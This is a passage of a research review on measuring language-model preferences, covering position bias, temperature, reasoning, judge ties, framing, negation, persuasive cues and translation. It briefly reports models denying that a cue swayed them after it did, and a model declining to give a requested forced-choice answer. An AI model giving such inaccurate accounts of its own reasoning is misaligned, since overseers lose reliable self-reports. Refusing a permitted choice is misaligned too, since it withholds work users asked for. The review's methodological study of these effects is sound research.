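A correlation over 500 outcomes is also a poor measure of whether close pairs keep their order. If the utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a second measurement adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the two measurements is 0.995. Yet two outcomes 0.1 apart would swap places about 24 per cent of the time, and roughly 7,000 of the 124,750 pairs would be at least that close.

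Other studies found that temperature has little effect on rankings or scores. Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare 15 countries on six traits at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8, then checked the rankings against those at temperature 1. The average rank correlation was at least 0.976 at every temperature, and countries moved by an average of about half a place or less, far less than when the surrounding task changed. In *GYROval*, switching from temperature 0 to the developers' recommended settings made no significant difference to the cultural value scores of any of the eleven models.

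Individual answers vary more. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), yes/no answers at temperatures 1.0 and 0.6 agreed 96 per cent of the time in English and 90 per cent in Hungarian. Some of these disagreements would also occur between two runs at the same temperature.

Sampling at temperature 0 can prevent the fit from recovering the distances between options. If every score gap is larger than the position effect, the better option wins every comparison in both orders, so the data determine only the ranking. At temperature 1, the model sometimes chooses the less preferred option, and the distance can be estimated from how often it does.

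### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a reasoning text before giving an answer. The sampling program draws every token of that text, so two runs can reach different answers by different routes. If *r* stands for a reasoning text, the probability of answering "A" is

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's reasoning texts conclude in favour of A and 40 per cent in favour of B, and the final letter almost always matches the conclusion. The model then answers "A" about 60 per cent of the time. But after any one text, the probability of "A" is close to either 1 or 0, so the letter probabilities after a single text greatly overstate the model's certainty. Lowering the temperature for the final letter alone would hardly change the 60 per cent.

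At temperature 0, a model that answers with a single letter gives the letter it would choose more often at temperature 1, but a model that reasons first can give the less common one, because the temperature also affects its reasoning. For example, a model's reasoning might start with "cost" 40 per cent of the time, "speed" 30 per cent and "safety" 30 per cent. If starting with "cost" always leads to B and the other two always lead to A, the model answers A 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it always starts with "cost" and so always answers B.

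*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) provides evidence that much of the randomness lies in the reasoning. Reasoning tokens made up 55 to 64 per cent of its models' output and were harder to predict than final-answer tokens, with an average penalty per token 1.15 to 1.73 times as high.

The early part of a model's reasoning may matter most. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) sampled eight reasoning texts for each prompt, cut them off at various points, and sampled eight final responses from each shortened text to see whether the model refused or complied. On a scale where 1 is an even split between refusing and complying, the variation was already below 0.2 with only the first fifth of the reasoning. A single split of about 95 to 5 would score 0.2. This does not prove that the first fifth determined the decision, because some prompts may lead to refusal whatever the reasoning.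 The test also left out the remaining reasoning, which could have changed the outcome.

*Concise-9B* (2026) checked a model's current answer at intervals during its reasoning on problems with correct answers, and found that the answer stopped changing later, at a median of 36 per cent of the way through the text. The median was 56 per cent for a model that stopped reasoning sooner after its answer had formed. Preference questions may differ because they have no correct answer to work out.

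Higher temperatures also reduce the reliability of reasoning models. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking twice as a judge on the same 100 items at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1. All three reliability measures fell as the temperature rose, although the differences between the models it judged kept the same direction.

Temperature 0 is also less dependable when the output is long, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and all the later text builds on that change. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can produce different reasoning even with the same prompt and random seed. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) avoids the problem by reading only the probabilities of the first token, but that measures what the model would answer without reasoning.

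Researchers therefore need to sample complete reasoning texts, because answers that share a text are almost identical. In the example with a 60–40 split, taking eight answers from each of eight texts gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 6 for one answer from each of 64 texts.

Sampling more reasoning texts does not remove the position effect. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, and often changed their choice when the order changed. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found smaller position effects in reasoning models, but it varied the position of a document in a long prompt, not the order of the options. In *GYROval*,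 turning reasoning on left 90 to 97 per cent of choices unchanged, so most answers, at least on its questions, did not depend on the reasoning text.

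## Does answering "A" in both orders mean indifference?

When a language model answers "A" in both orders, averaging over the orders records a tie, or 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct. They propose that models have learned to express indifference between two outcomes by giving a fixed answer, such as "A", when they must name one. But if the model has a weak preference that a position effect overrides, the average hides it.

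### The evidence for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues found that position effects became rarer in larger models but did not disappear. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they randomly chose five pairs on which the model did not reliably pick one outcome. GPT-4o often favoured "A" on these pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Each model tended to favour the same letter from pair to pair, as it would if it used that letter as a default answer when it had no preference.

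They support the hypothesis with an example. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When the sum was $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, GPT-4o chose the car in both orders. They conclude that GPT-4o has a meaningful preference between money and cars, and that it answers "A" twice when the two are worth about the same to it.

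They also compared, for a wide range of models, utilities fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging gave markedly better accuracy on held-out choices. Because averaging turns every "always A" pair into a 50–50 split, they take this improvement as strong evidence that these pairs are ties.

### A position effect would produce the same evidence

An invented model values the car at $2,500 and has a preference at every other sum. The score of a sum, relative to the car, is 1.5 × ln(sum/$2,500), and the position effect *b* is 1 in favour of the first option. The model always gives the more likely answer.

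| Sum | Score relative to the car | Log-odds of the money when listed first | Log-odds of the money when listed second | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 | The car both times |
| $3,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | "A" both times |
| $10,000 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | The money both times |

This model gives the same six answers as GPT-4o, although it prefers the $3,000 to the car. It answers "A" twice for any sum between about $1,300 and $4,900, because in that range its preference is smaller than *b*. The example shows that GPT-4o takes the outcomes into account, since a model that ignored them would have answered "A" twice at all three sums, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o has a preference inside the range.

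The improvement in fit is no more decisive, because averaging the two orders would improve it whether or not the model is indifferent. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 pairs in one random order each, and the first slot decides 20 of the answers. In about 10 of those 20, the first option is the one the model likes less. Even scores that ranked every pair correctly would then match only about 90 of the 100 answers, and the 10 misleading answers would also distort the scores fitted to them. Averaging removes this noise by replacing each of the 20 answers with 0.5. If the model were instead indifferent on those 20 pairs, the order would decide the answers just as arbitrarily, and averaging would help for the same reason. Averaging the held-out answers as well would also remove the arbitrary ones from the test, whatever their cause.

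A consistent lean towards one letter also fits both accounts, since a constant *b* always pushes the same way. The colour and résumé results are harder to explain with a single placeholder, because the same model favoured the first slot among good options and the second among poor ones. A model could use different placeholders for good and bad ties, but nobody has proposed a reason why it would.

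Some evidence does support Mazeika and colleagues. In the investment experiments, the position effect in Qwen 3 14B was much stronger for identical portfolios than for trade-offs, which a constant *b* would not produce. The model may therefore respond differently to exact ties, but this doesn't mean that every pair for which it gives the same letter in both orders is a tie.

### Robust and fragile preferences

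Yin and colleagues propose instead that a model can have a genuine preference that reverses when the options are reordered. They classify each pair by its probability, averaged over both orders, at two temperatures.

| Classification | Preferred option's probability at temperature 0 | Preferred option's probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | About 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Fragile preference | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
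| Indifference | About 0.5 (either option) | 0.5 (either option) |

At temperature 0, a model with a fragile preference can behave identically to an indifferent one, because both may choose the same slot every time. Yin and colleagues give an example with two options, *a* and *b*, whose utilities are 5 and 5.1. Whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model chooses *a* when *a* comes first, by 5.2 to 5.1, and *b* when *b* comes first, by 5.3 to 5. It therefore chooses each option half the time, although *b* has the higher utility.

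They represent temperature 1 by adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility, with every value equally likely. When *b* comes first, it wins unless the random amount is below −0.3, which gives it a probability of 0.875. When *a* comes first, *a* wins unless the amount is below −0.1, so *b* wins with probability 0.375. Averaged over the two orders, *b* wins with probability 0.625. If both utilities were 5, the first option would win 75 per cent of the time and *b*'s average would be 0.5.

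To apply this test, Yin and colleagues compared each of their twelve colour pairs 600 times at temperature 1, half in each order. All twelve had looked like ties at temperature 0. They did the same for twelve pairs of résumés, using two names that had produced little name bias when compared with each other. The table gives the more popular option's share of choices. An asterisk marks each preference they found to be significant.

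| Model and task | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 53% | 56%* | 55%* | 56%* |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 54%* | 51% | 64%* | 61%* |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 53% | 54%* | 52% | 65%* |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 50% | 57%* | 57%* | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 57%* | 52% | 66%* | 54%* |

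Eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs showed a significant preference. The published p-values for colours match one-sided tests, while the résumé results match two-sided tests. One-sided tests are too lenient when either colour could turn out to be the favourite. With two-sided tests, seven colour pairs are significant, and only the three with the largest differences remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests.

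Those three are still a serious problem for the view that choosing the same slot in both orders always means indifference. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64 per cent of the time, and chose the second slot about 80 per cent of the time. These figures imply a score gap of about 1.0 and a position effect of about −1.7. Without the position effect, the model would choose Pale Linen roughly 74 per cent of the time. At temperature 0, its answers did not show this preference.

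A result near 50 per cent is harder to interpret. If the random amount in the example with *a* and *b* never exceeded 0.1 in either direction, the first option would still win every time at temperature 1, and the average across both orders would be 0.5 even though the utilities differ. Four of the seven résumé pairs without a significant preference came from tiers in which the model had chosen one slot at least 99 per cent of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 probably did not add enough randomness to reveal a weak preference in those tiers, so those four pairs are poor evidence of indifference.

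### Averaging inside the test

Yin and colleagues say that averaging cannot reliably correct position bias, because a strong bias gives both options the same score. Yet their own test averages over both orders. The claim and the test are compatible if the objection is to averaging answers that position has already determined, as at temperature 0. The test relies on the average still favouring the option with the higher score when some randomness remains, as the algebra of a constant *b* shows.

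It also relies on both options gaining equally from the favoured position. Suppose two colours have equal scores, but coming first adds 2 to the log-odds of one and 1 to those of the other. The colour that gains 2 wins 88 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second, an average of about 57 per cent. With 600 comparisons, the test would classify this as a fragile preference. Yin and colleagues found that the direction of the position effect depends on how good the options are, so even a small difference in quality within a pair could produce unequal gains. This could account for some of the averages between 53 and 57 per cent, but larger averages would need a larger difference in gains.

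Temperature can also change the number of apparent ties on a fixed set of questions. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge pairs of responses from benchmarks that specify the correct choice. They collected votes in groups of four, two for each order, and counted a two–two split as a tie. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 increased the share of ties by about 20 percentage points, even though the responses were no more alike. Position may not explain the whole increase, because the judge also reacted to the wording of the prompt. But Feng and colleagues show mathematically that a position effect can create ties even when a judge favours the correct response.

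### Judges that can declare a tie

A null test gives a judge two equally good options. If the judge is allowed to declare a tie, it doesn't need to answer "A" as a placeholder, so the test shows whether it detects and reports ties.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models compare each of 102 responses with an exact copy of itself, once under neutral instructions and once under strict ones. Both models declared a tie every time. When the researchers repeated the test with two other models, the only exceptions were 2 of the 102 comparisons by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b under neutral instructions. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran 1,200 comparisons of identical responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 400 with DeepSeek V4-Flash, and all 1,600 were ties.

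Usami and colleagues also tested options that were equivalent but not identical. For 96 programming tasks, three models compared two correct programs written in different ways. A separate check confirmed that both programs gave the same output on every permitted input. The models declared a tie in all 1,152 comparisons. They usually chose the correct program when the other one was faulty, so they were not calling every pair a tie.

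These results make the indifference hypothesis more plausible for exact ties. Models can recognise such ties, and in the investment experiments, which offered no tie option, several models nearly always chose the same slot when the options were identical. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and neither null test repeated the same pairs as forced choices.

The hypothesis also requires the reverse, that a model that picks the same slot in both orders is indifferent. Another test by Usami and colleagues counts against this. They wrote 60 pairs of responses that differed in wording but met the same checklist of requirements. Three models judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

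| Judge | Tie in both orders | Same slot won twice | Same response won twice | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 32 | 27 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34 | 5 | 0 | 21 |

All three models had declared a tie when comparing each of 40 ordinary texts with an exact copy, so they could use that answer. Llama 3.1 8B still chose the same slot in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs. It can't have been using the slot as a substitute for a tie, because a tie was available. Responses that meet the same checklist may still differ in quality, but a model that detected a clear difference would have picked the same response in both orders.

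Qwen2.5 32B fits the hypothesis better, with ties in both orders for more than half of the pairs. This difference between models is a reason to test the hypothesis on each one separately. Mazeika and colleagues' evidence from GPT-4o may not apply to a small Llama model, and the colour results from small models may not apply to GPT-4o.

### What a declared tie can measure

Whether a judge declares a tie also depends on how the instructions describe ties. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B stricter instructions, it stopped choosing between responses that met the same checklist. But when one response met an extra requirement, the model picked it only 50 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent, mostly because it now declared ties.

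Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with citations. They added source labels and other signs of evidence to one of two responses without changing its substance. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 86 per cent of comparisons on one set of questions and declared a tie in the other 14 per cent. Strict instructions to ignore presentation turned all of these choices into ties.

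They then used 100 pairs in which both responses gave the correct final answer but one left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators independently preferred the complete response in 91 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time under the plain prompt. When instructed to judge correctness first and use the completeness of the support only to break ties, it declared ties in 28.5 per cent of comparisons. Under the strictest prompt, which required a tie whenever the final answers were the same and correct, GPT-5.5 declared one 98 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore declare a tie because it detected no difference, or because it was instructed to ignore the difference it detected.

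### The same dilemmas through different software

The tendency to repeat a letter can also vary while the options stay the same. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* asked nine models about 18 value dilemmas, 20 times in each order, and counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would be locked on about 6 of the 18. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which is not clearly above chance. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11, including one where it answered "B" all 40 times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18.

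These answers came through the software people ordinarily use to reach each model. When the researchers sent the same dilemmas to Opus directly through Anthropic's programming interface, its locked share fell from 61 to 39 per cent, and to 22 per cent with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek's share fell from 100 to 22 per cent when the researchers used its own interface and allowed it to reason.

Changing the software replaced many of the repeated letters with consistent choices, which should not have happened if the letters had expressed a settled indifference between the two values. Reasoning might create a preference instead of revealing one, and the paper does not treat the answers given after reasoning as the models' true values. But this doesn't explain the first drop for Opus, because reasoning was off both before and after it. The software's hidden instructions may have contributed. In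 a separate test, adding instructions like those given to AI agents changed the choices of both Opus and Sonnet.

In the same experiment, Opus refused to choose in 10 per cent of its answers through the programming interface, sometimes on the grounds that a single letter would misrepresent a judgment that depended on the situation. It never refused through the ordinary software. Some of its repeated letters may therefore have meant "it depends" rather than "the two options are equally good".

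Refusals can even make a dilemma look locked. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to pick a letter in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma, but the researchers' original program counted any "A" or "B" it found in those refusals as a choice. The apparent lock disappeared when they counted only answers that began with a letter.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could turn the money-and-car example into a real test by asking about many sums between $1,000 and $10,000, in both orders, and sampling each question repeatedly at temperature 1. Indifference and a weak preference would then produce different results across the range of sums where the model usually answers "A" in both orders. The figures for the weak preference come from the invented model above.

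| Measurement | The model is indifferent across the range | Position overrides a weak preference |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the money, averaged over both orders | About 50% throughout | Rises from 35% at $1,500 to 64% at $4,000 |
| Range of sums when the position effect is half as strong | Unchanged | Narrows from $1,300–$4,900 to $1,800–$3,500 |

The change in the range is more informative because it does not depend on averaging. Researchers would need to weaken the position effect without changing the outcomes. A different prompt format may do this, as the compact layout did for Ministral 3 8B in the investment experiments. A new format could also alter the preferences, so researchers should try several and check that the model values the car at about the same sum in each. They should measure the position effect on other pairs of different outcomes, not on identical options.

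Another version of the test would let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds two answers to moral dilemmas, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases that the model cannot decide. It reports how often these answers occur but excludes them when ranking the model's values. In the money-and-car test, they would be the main result. An indifferent model should answer "Equal" at the sums where it had answered "A" in both orders, and a model that was using "A" to avoid the question should answer "Depends". GPT-4o chose a neutral point when researchers offered it one in questions about human lives, but that does not show what it means when GPT-4o gives the same letter in both orders in other comparisons.

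The extra answers have their own position and label effects, so the experiment should vary their positions and letters. It also needs control pairs, some identical and some with a small but clear difference, to show how readily the model answers "Equal". A model with a weak preference between $3,000 and a car might still answer "Equal" if the instructions define equality loosely.

Strict indifference can be tested by comparing sums of money with each other. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000, and also between the car and $3,500, should be indifferent between the two sums. A model that answered "A" in both orders when comparing the car with each sum would almost certainly still choose $3,500 over $3,000 in either order. If so, it could not be strictly indifferent in both comparisons with the car. It might have a weak preference that position overrides, or it might have no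 exact value for the car. In the second case, a score fitted to the averaged answers would give the car a precise value that the model's choices do not support.

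## Experiments that reword or translate the question

A forced-choice prompt contains many words besides the two outcomes, and the researcher could have worded these parts differently. Changes to this wording differ in how a consistent chooser should respond to them, but studies often call any such change "framing" or "prompt sensitivity".

| Change | One version | Another version | What a consistent chooser does |
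|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Choose the portfolio you prefer" | "Select the portfolio you prefer" | Makes the same choice |
| Framing | "a post unsafe for people" | "a contested idea raising an open debate" | Makes the same choice, if both versions convey the same facts |
| Negation | "He should rob the store" | "He should not rob the store" | Agrees with at most one of them |
| Translation | "Which option do you prefer?" | "你更喜欢哪个选项？" | Makes the same choice, unless the language gives a reason to choose differently |

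The framing example comes from *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and the negation example comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026).

### Three layouts for the same portfolios

The investment experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* are a good test of paraphrasing because two numbers describe each portfolio, regardless of wording. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models the same portfolios in three layouts. The original layout describes each option in a sentence. The compact layout replaces the sentences with figures, each after an equals sign. The third layout keeps full sentences but changes the vocabulary, for example from "Option A" to "Portfolio A".

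For each layout, they estimated the model's risk aversion, the number β in the utility function μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in per cent. A model with a higher β gives up more return to avoid risk. The table shows β multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Original | Compact | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
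| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

A model with a β of 5.7 on the table's scale would be indifferent between a portfolio that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. A model with a higher β would choose the first, safer portfolio. By these estimates, Ministral 3 8B would choose the safer portfolio in the original layout and the riskier one in the other two. Gemma 2 9B would switch to the riskier portfolio when the sentences are reworded. Llama 3.1 8B would choose the safer portfolio in the original layout and the riskier one in the compact layout, and would be almost indifferent in the third. The other four models would choose the riskier portfolio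 in all three layouts.

Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case, because it responded only weakly to returns in every layout. But position effects cannot explain the differences between layouts, since Buchanan and Foster averaged the log-odds over both option orders. A test for cycles would not have detected these differences either. Llama 3.1 8B passed at least about 98 per cent of the transitivity checks in each layout, but its choices implied a different attitude to risk each time.

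### Small edits and the noise floor

Rewording experiments, like swap experiments, need a baseline for how much answers change by chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither were at fault, or asked for more information. The researchers ran each original post three times and used the most common verdict as the baseline.

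They then made small edits to the posts, such as deleting a sentence, changing the weather or adding an irrelevant detail. These edits changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. Verdicts on 8.3 per cent of the unedited posts had differed across the three runs, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that the edits had little effect beyond chance variation.

This comparison probably sets the noise floor too high. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability *p*, the chance that three runs do not all agree is 3*p*(1−*p*). The chance that a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three is

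$$p(1-p)\,[1 + 4p(1-p)]$$

which is between a third and two-thirds as large. Chance alone would therefore change roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent of verdicts, so the edits probably had a small effect. For GPT-4.1, the edits changed 7.3 per cent of verdicts, when chance would explain at most about 2.6.

Moving the instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 unedited posts, the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to tell a model how to behave. This changed 22.5 per cent of the verdicts overall, with rates ranging from 11 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1.

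As with position effects, verdicts changed most in close cases. Across all the edits to the posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed the other party.

### Framing compared with paraphrase

Hwang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They recorded which of two options a model chose, then rewrote the scenario or the options to favour the one it had not chosen. Some rewrites emphasized values that supported that option. Others described its consequences as immediate and those of the model's original choice as distant. A third kind made the option more vivid, turning "censor the post" into "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". For comparison, they also paraphrased the same passages without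 any framing.

This table averages the flip rates of the three models.

| Type of framing | Choices changed by framing | Choices changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on particular values | 41% | 20% |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid description | 13% | 15% |

The paper reports an average flip rate of 28.6 per cent. Paraphrasing alone changed about 18 per cent of choices, so framing added only about 10 points, and vivid language added nothing. The researchers also aimed each framing against the model's original choice, which made flips more likely. A framing chosen without regard to that choice would presumably cause fewer.

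Some of these framings also change the information in the question. One scenario describes a post with "harmful ideology", and a reframed version calls it "a contested idea raising an open debate", which gives a reader less reason to think the post is harmful. In medical triage, the framing of time changed 79 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's choices, compared with 12 per cent in the moral dilemmas. Doctors give priority to patients with urgent needs, so a model that prefers the option with immediate consequences may be using the description sensibly.

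van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar problem when they changed a story's point of view. Retelling the Reddit posts in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. However, a version that kept the first person and only removed the forum's vocabulary, ending with "Am I at fault?", still changed 21.3 per cent. Most of the effect therefore did not require a change of narrator. Both rewrites moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming both or neither. The models may have learned how the forum's members usually judge such posts, and followed that custom less when the post no longer looked like one from the forum.

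### Should and should not

Negation appears to avoid arguments about meaning, because logic determines how the two answers should relate. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The researchers collected 30 answers to each version at a temperature of 0.7.

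| Models | Agreed that the person should act | Agreed that the person should not act |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four models from Chinese developers | 37% | 79% |

If a model always accepts exactly one of the two statements, its percentages add up to 100. The total for the Chinese models is 116, so they must sometimes have agreed with both statements. The small models' total is 47, so they often rejected both. Rejecting both can be consistent, because someone may think that an action is allowed but not required. Elkins and Chun considered this explanation and had two people classify 198 responses, only one of which described the action as allowed but not required.

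The classifications suggest another explanation. The prompt did not define agreement, so "disagree" could mean that the model rejected the statement or that it disapproved of the action. In the robbery dilemma, the US models disagreed with "He should not rob the store" 98 per cent of the time. It seems unlikely that these answers reflect real support for the robbery, but the study counted them all as support. Of the 102 classified responses that the study counted as support for an action, 39 did not support it, including 25 that opposed it.

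This correction changes the measured effect of negation. Averaged over the 16 models, scored support for the actions rose from about 28 per cent with "should" to 42 per cent with "should not". In the human classifications, support fell from 34 to 26 per cent. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the reversal was in the one-word answers rather than in the views the models went on to explain.

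The paper's largest figure, a rise in scored support from 24 to 100 per cent among the small models, comes from a different pair of wordings. The second took the form "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Disagreeing with this is understandable because it mentions abandoning the daughter. Elkins and Chun do not attribute the result to negation alone.

Random sampling does not explain the remaining inconsistency. The gap between a model's highest and lowest support across all four wordings did not shrink at temperature 0. It was 18 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning reduced Grok 4.1's gap from 47 points to 20.

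### Pushing the model one way, then the other

Another kind of experiment adds a sentence that favours one option, then changes it to favour the other. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups they would save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in a feature such as age, wealth or nationality. The researchers then added a cue such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups, and repeated the question with the cue favouring the other group. They presented each comparison in both orders.

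The reversal separates following the cue from reacting to the extra sentence in some other way. Let *c* be the pull in the direction of the cue, and *m* a shift towards the young that happens whichever group the cue favours. In log-odds of saving the young,

$$\text{change} = \begin{cases} m + c & \text{if the cue favours the young} \\ m - c & \text{if the cue favours the old} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model saves the young 50 per cent of the time without a cue, 70 per cent with a cue for the young, and 45 per cent with a cue for the old. The changes in log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20, so *c* is 0.52 and *m* is 0.32. A researcher who tested only the cue for the young would have attributed the whole change of 0.85 to obedience.

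Across five model families, with and without reasoning, the cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in this task. The shift was 17.7 points on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts. Repeating the question without a cue shifted choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In one extreme case, a single sentence about what a helpful assistant would favour moved a DeepSeek model's choice rate from 47 per cent without a cue to 2 or 95 per cent.

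Cues often had unequal effects in the two directions. In the life-saving task, 44 per cent of the conditions where a model showed no detectable preference without a cue had a significant asymmetry, which corresponds to a nonzero *m*. A model that looks neutral without a cue can therefore be easier to push one way than the other.

Some cues backfired. In the life-saving task, 17.7 per cent of the significant effects went against the cue, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The researchers asked models afterwards whether anything had tried to influence them. In 78 per cent of the backfire trials, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. A model's own account is therefore a poor check on whether the wording influenced it.

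van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a backfire too. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Over all the posts, adding such a defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points.

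A shift caused by a cue is not always an artifact. An assistant has some reason to consider what its user wants, and a man's certainty that he did nothing wrong may be evidence of how he treats his girlfriend. The results matter for preference studies mainly because an ordinary prompt can contain such cues by accident. Reasoning does not reliably remove their effects. In the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues, it weakened the effect of emotional appeals and stated user preferences but strengthened the effect of showing the model three example choices.

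### The same question in another language

In an early comparison, *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) gave six models a 24-question survey of cultural values in English and Chinese. They also shuffled the answer options in English, and expressed both effects relative to the differences between people from nine countries. Changing the language had a clearly larger effect than shuffling in four models, about the same effect in one, and a smaller effect in Qwen-14B. Their conclusion that language was the most important influence is a little stronger than these results support.

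The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues, which found that models' moral judgments agree well with human preferences in some languages and poorly in others. Studies of this kind usually compare models with the people in the original Moral Machine experiment, which collected decisions about dilemmas facing self-driving cars.

A model may answer a question differently in Chinese than in English because it is reading Chinese text or because it is reasoning in Chinese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated these two causes by testing every combination of dilemma language and reasoning language. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

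Li and colleagues tested nine models on all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language, using 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Changing the language of the dilemma shifted the models' verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2. Both figures average absolute changes, so chance differences inflate them. The instruction for Chinese reasoning also told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", so some of the larger effect may come from the assigned identity. They included a style-control experiment to address this concern.

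### Artifact or different values?

A difference between languages may be an artifact of poor translation, weaker comprehension, or a stronger tendency to give a particular answer in one language. For example, most models in the study by Li and colleagues blamed the narrator less often in Chinese. A general tendency towards leniency in Chinese could produce that result without any difference in values.

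The other explanation, which Zhong and colleagues favour, is that the model has learned different values from texts in different languages. The effect of the reasoning language gives this explanation some support, because it occurs even when the dilemma's text stays the same and so cannot result from a poor translation of the dilemma.

If models had learned each community's values, their answers should differ between languages much as those communities differ. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested this in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgments changed with the language, but their reasoning varied much less, and utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six languages. The links between values and judgments in each language matched those measured in the corresponding human communities in only a few cases, and inconsistently. This is evidence against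 the idea that a model questioned in Hindi answers as Hindi speakers would, though it could still have learned something else from Hindi texts.

If a model's answers change with the language because it uses the language to guess who is asking, stating a person's nationality should have a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues told models to answer as people of nine nationalities, and the answers changed little, much less than answers differ among people from those countries. This makes the guessing explanation less likely for those models, but they were all released by early 2024, and newer models may respond more to information about who is asking.

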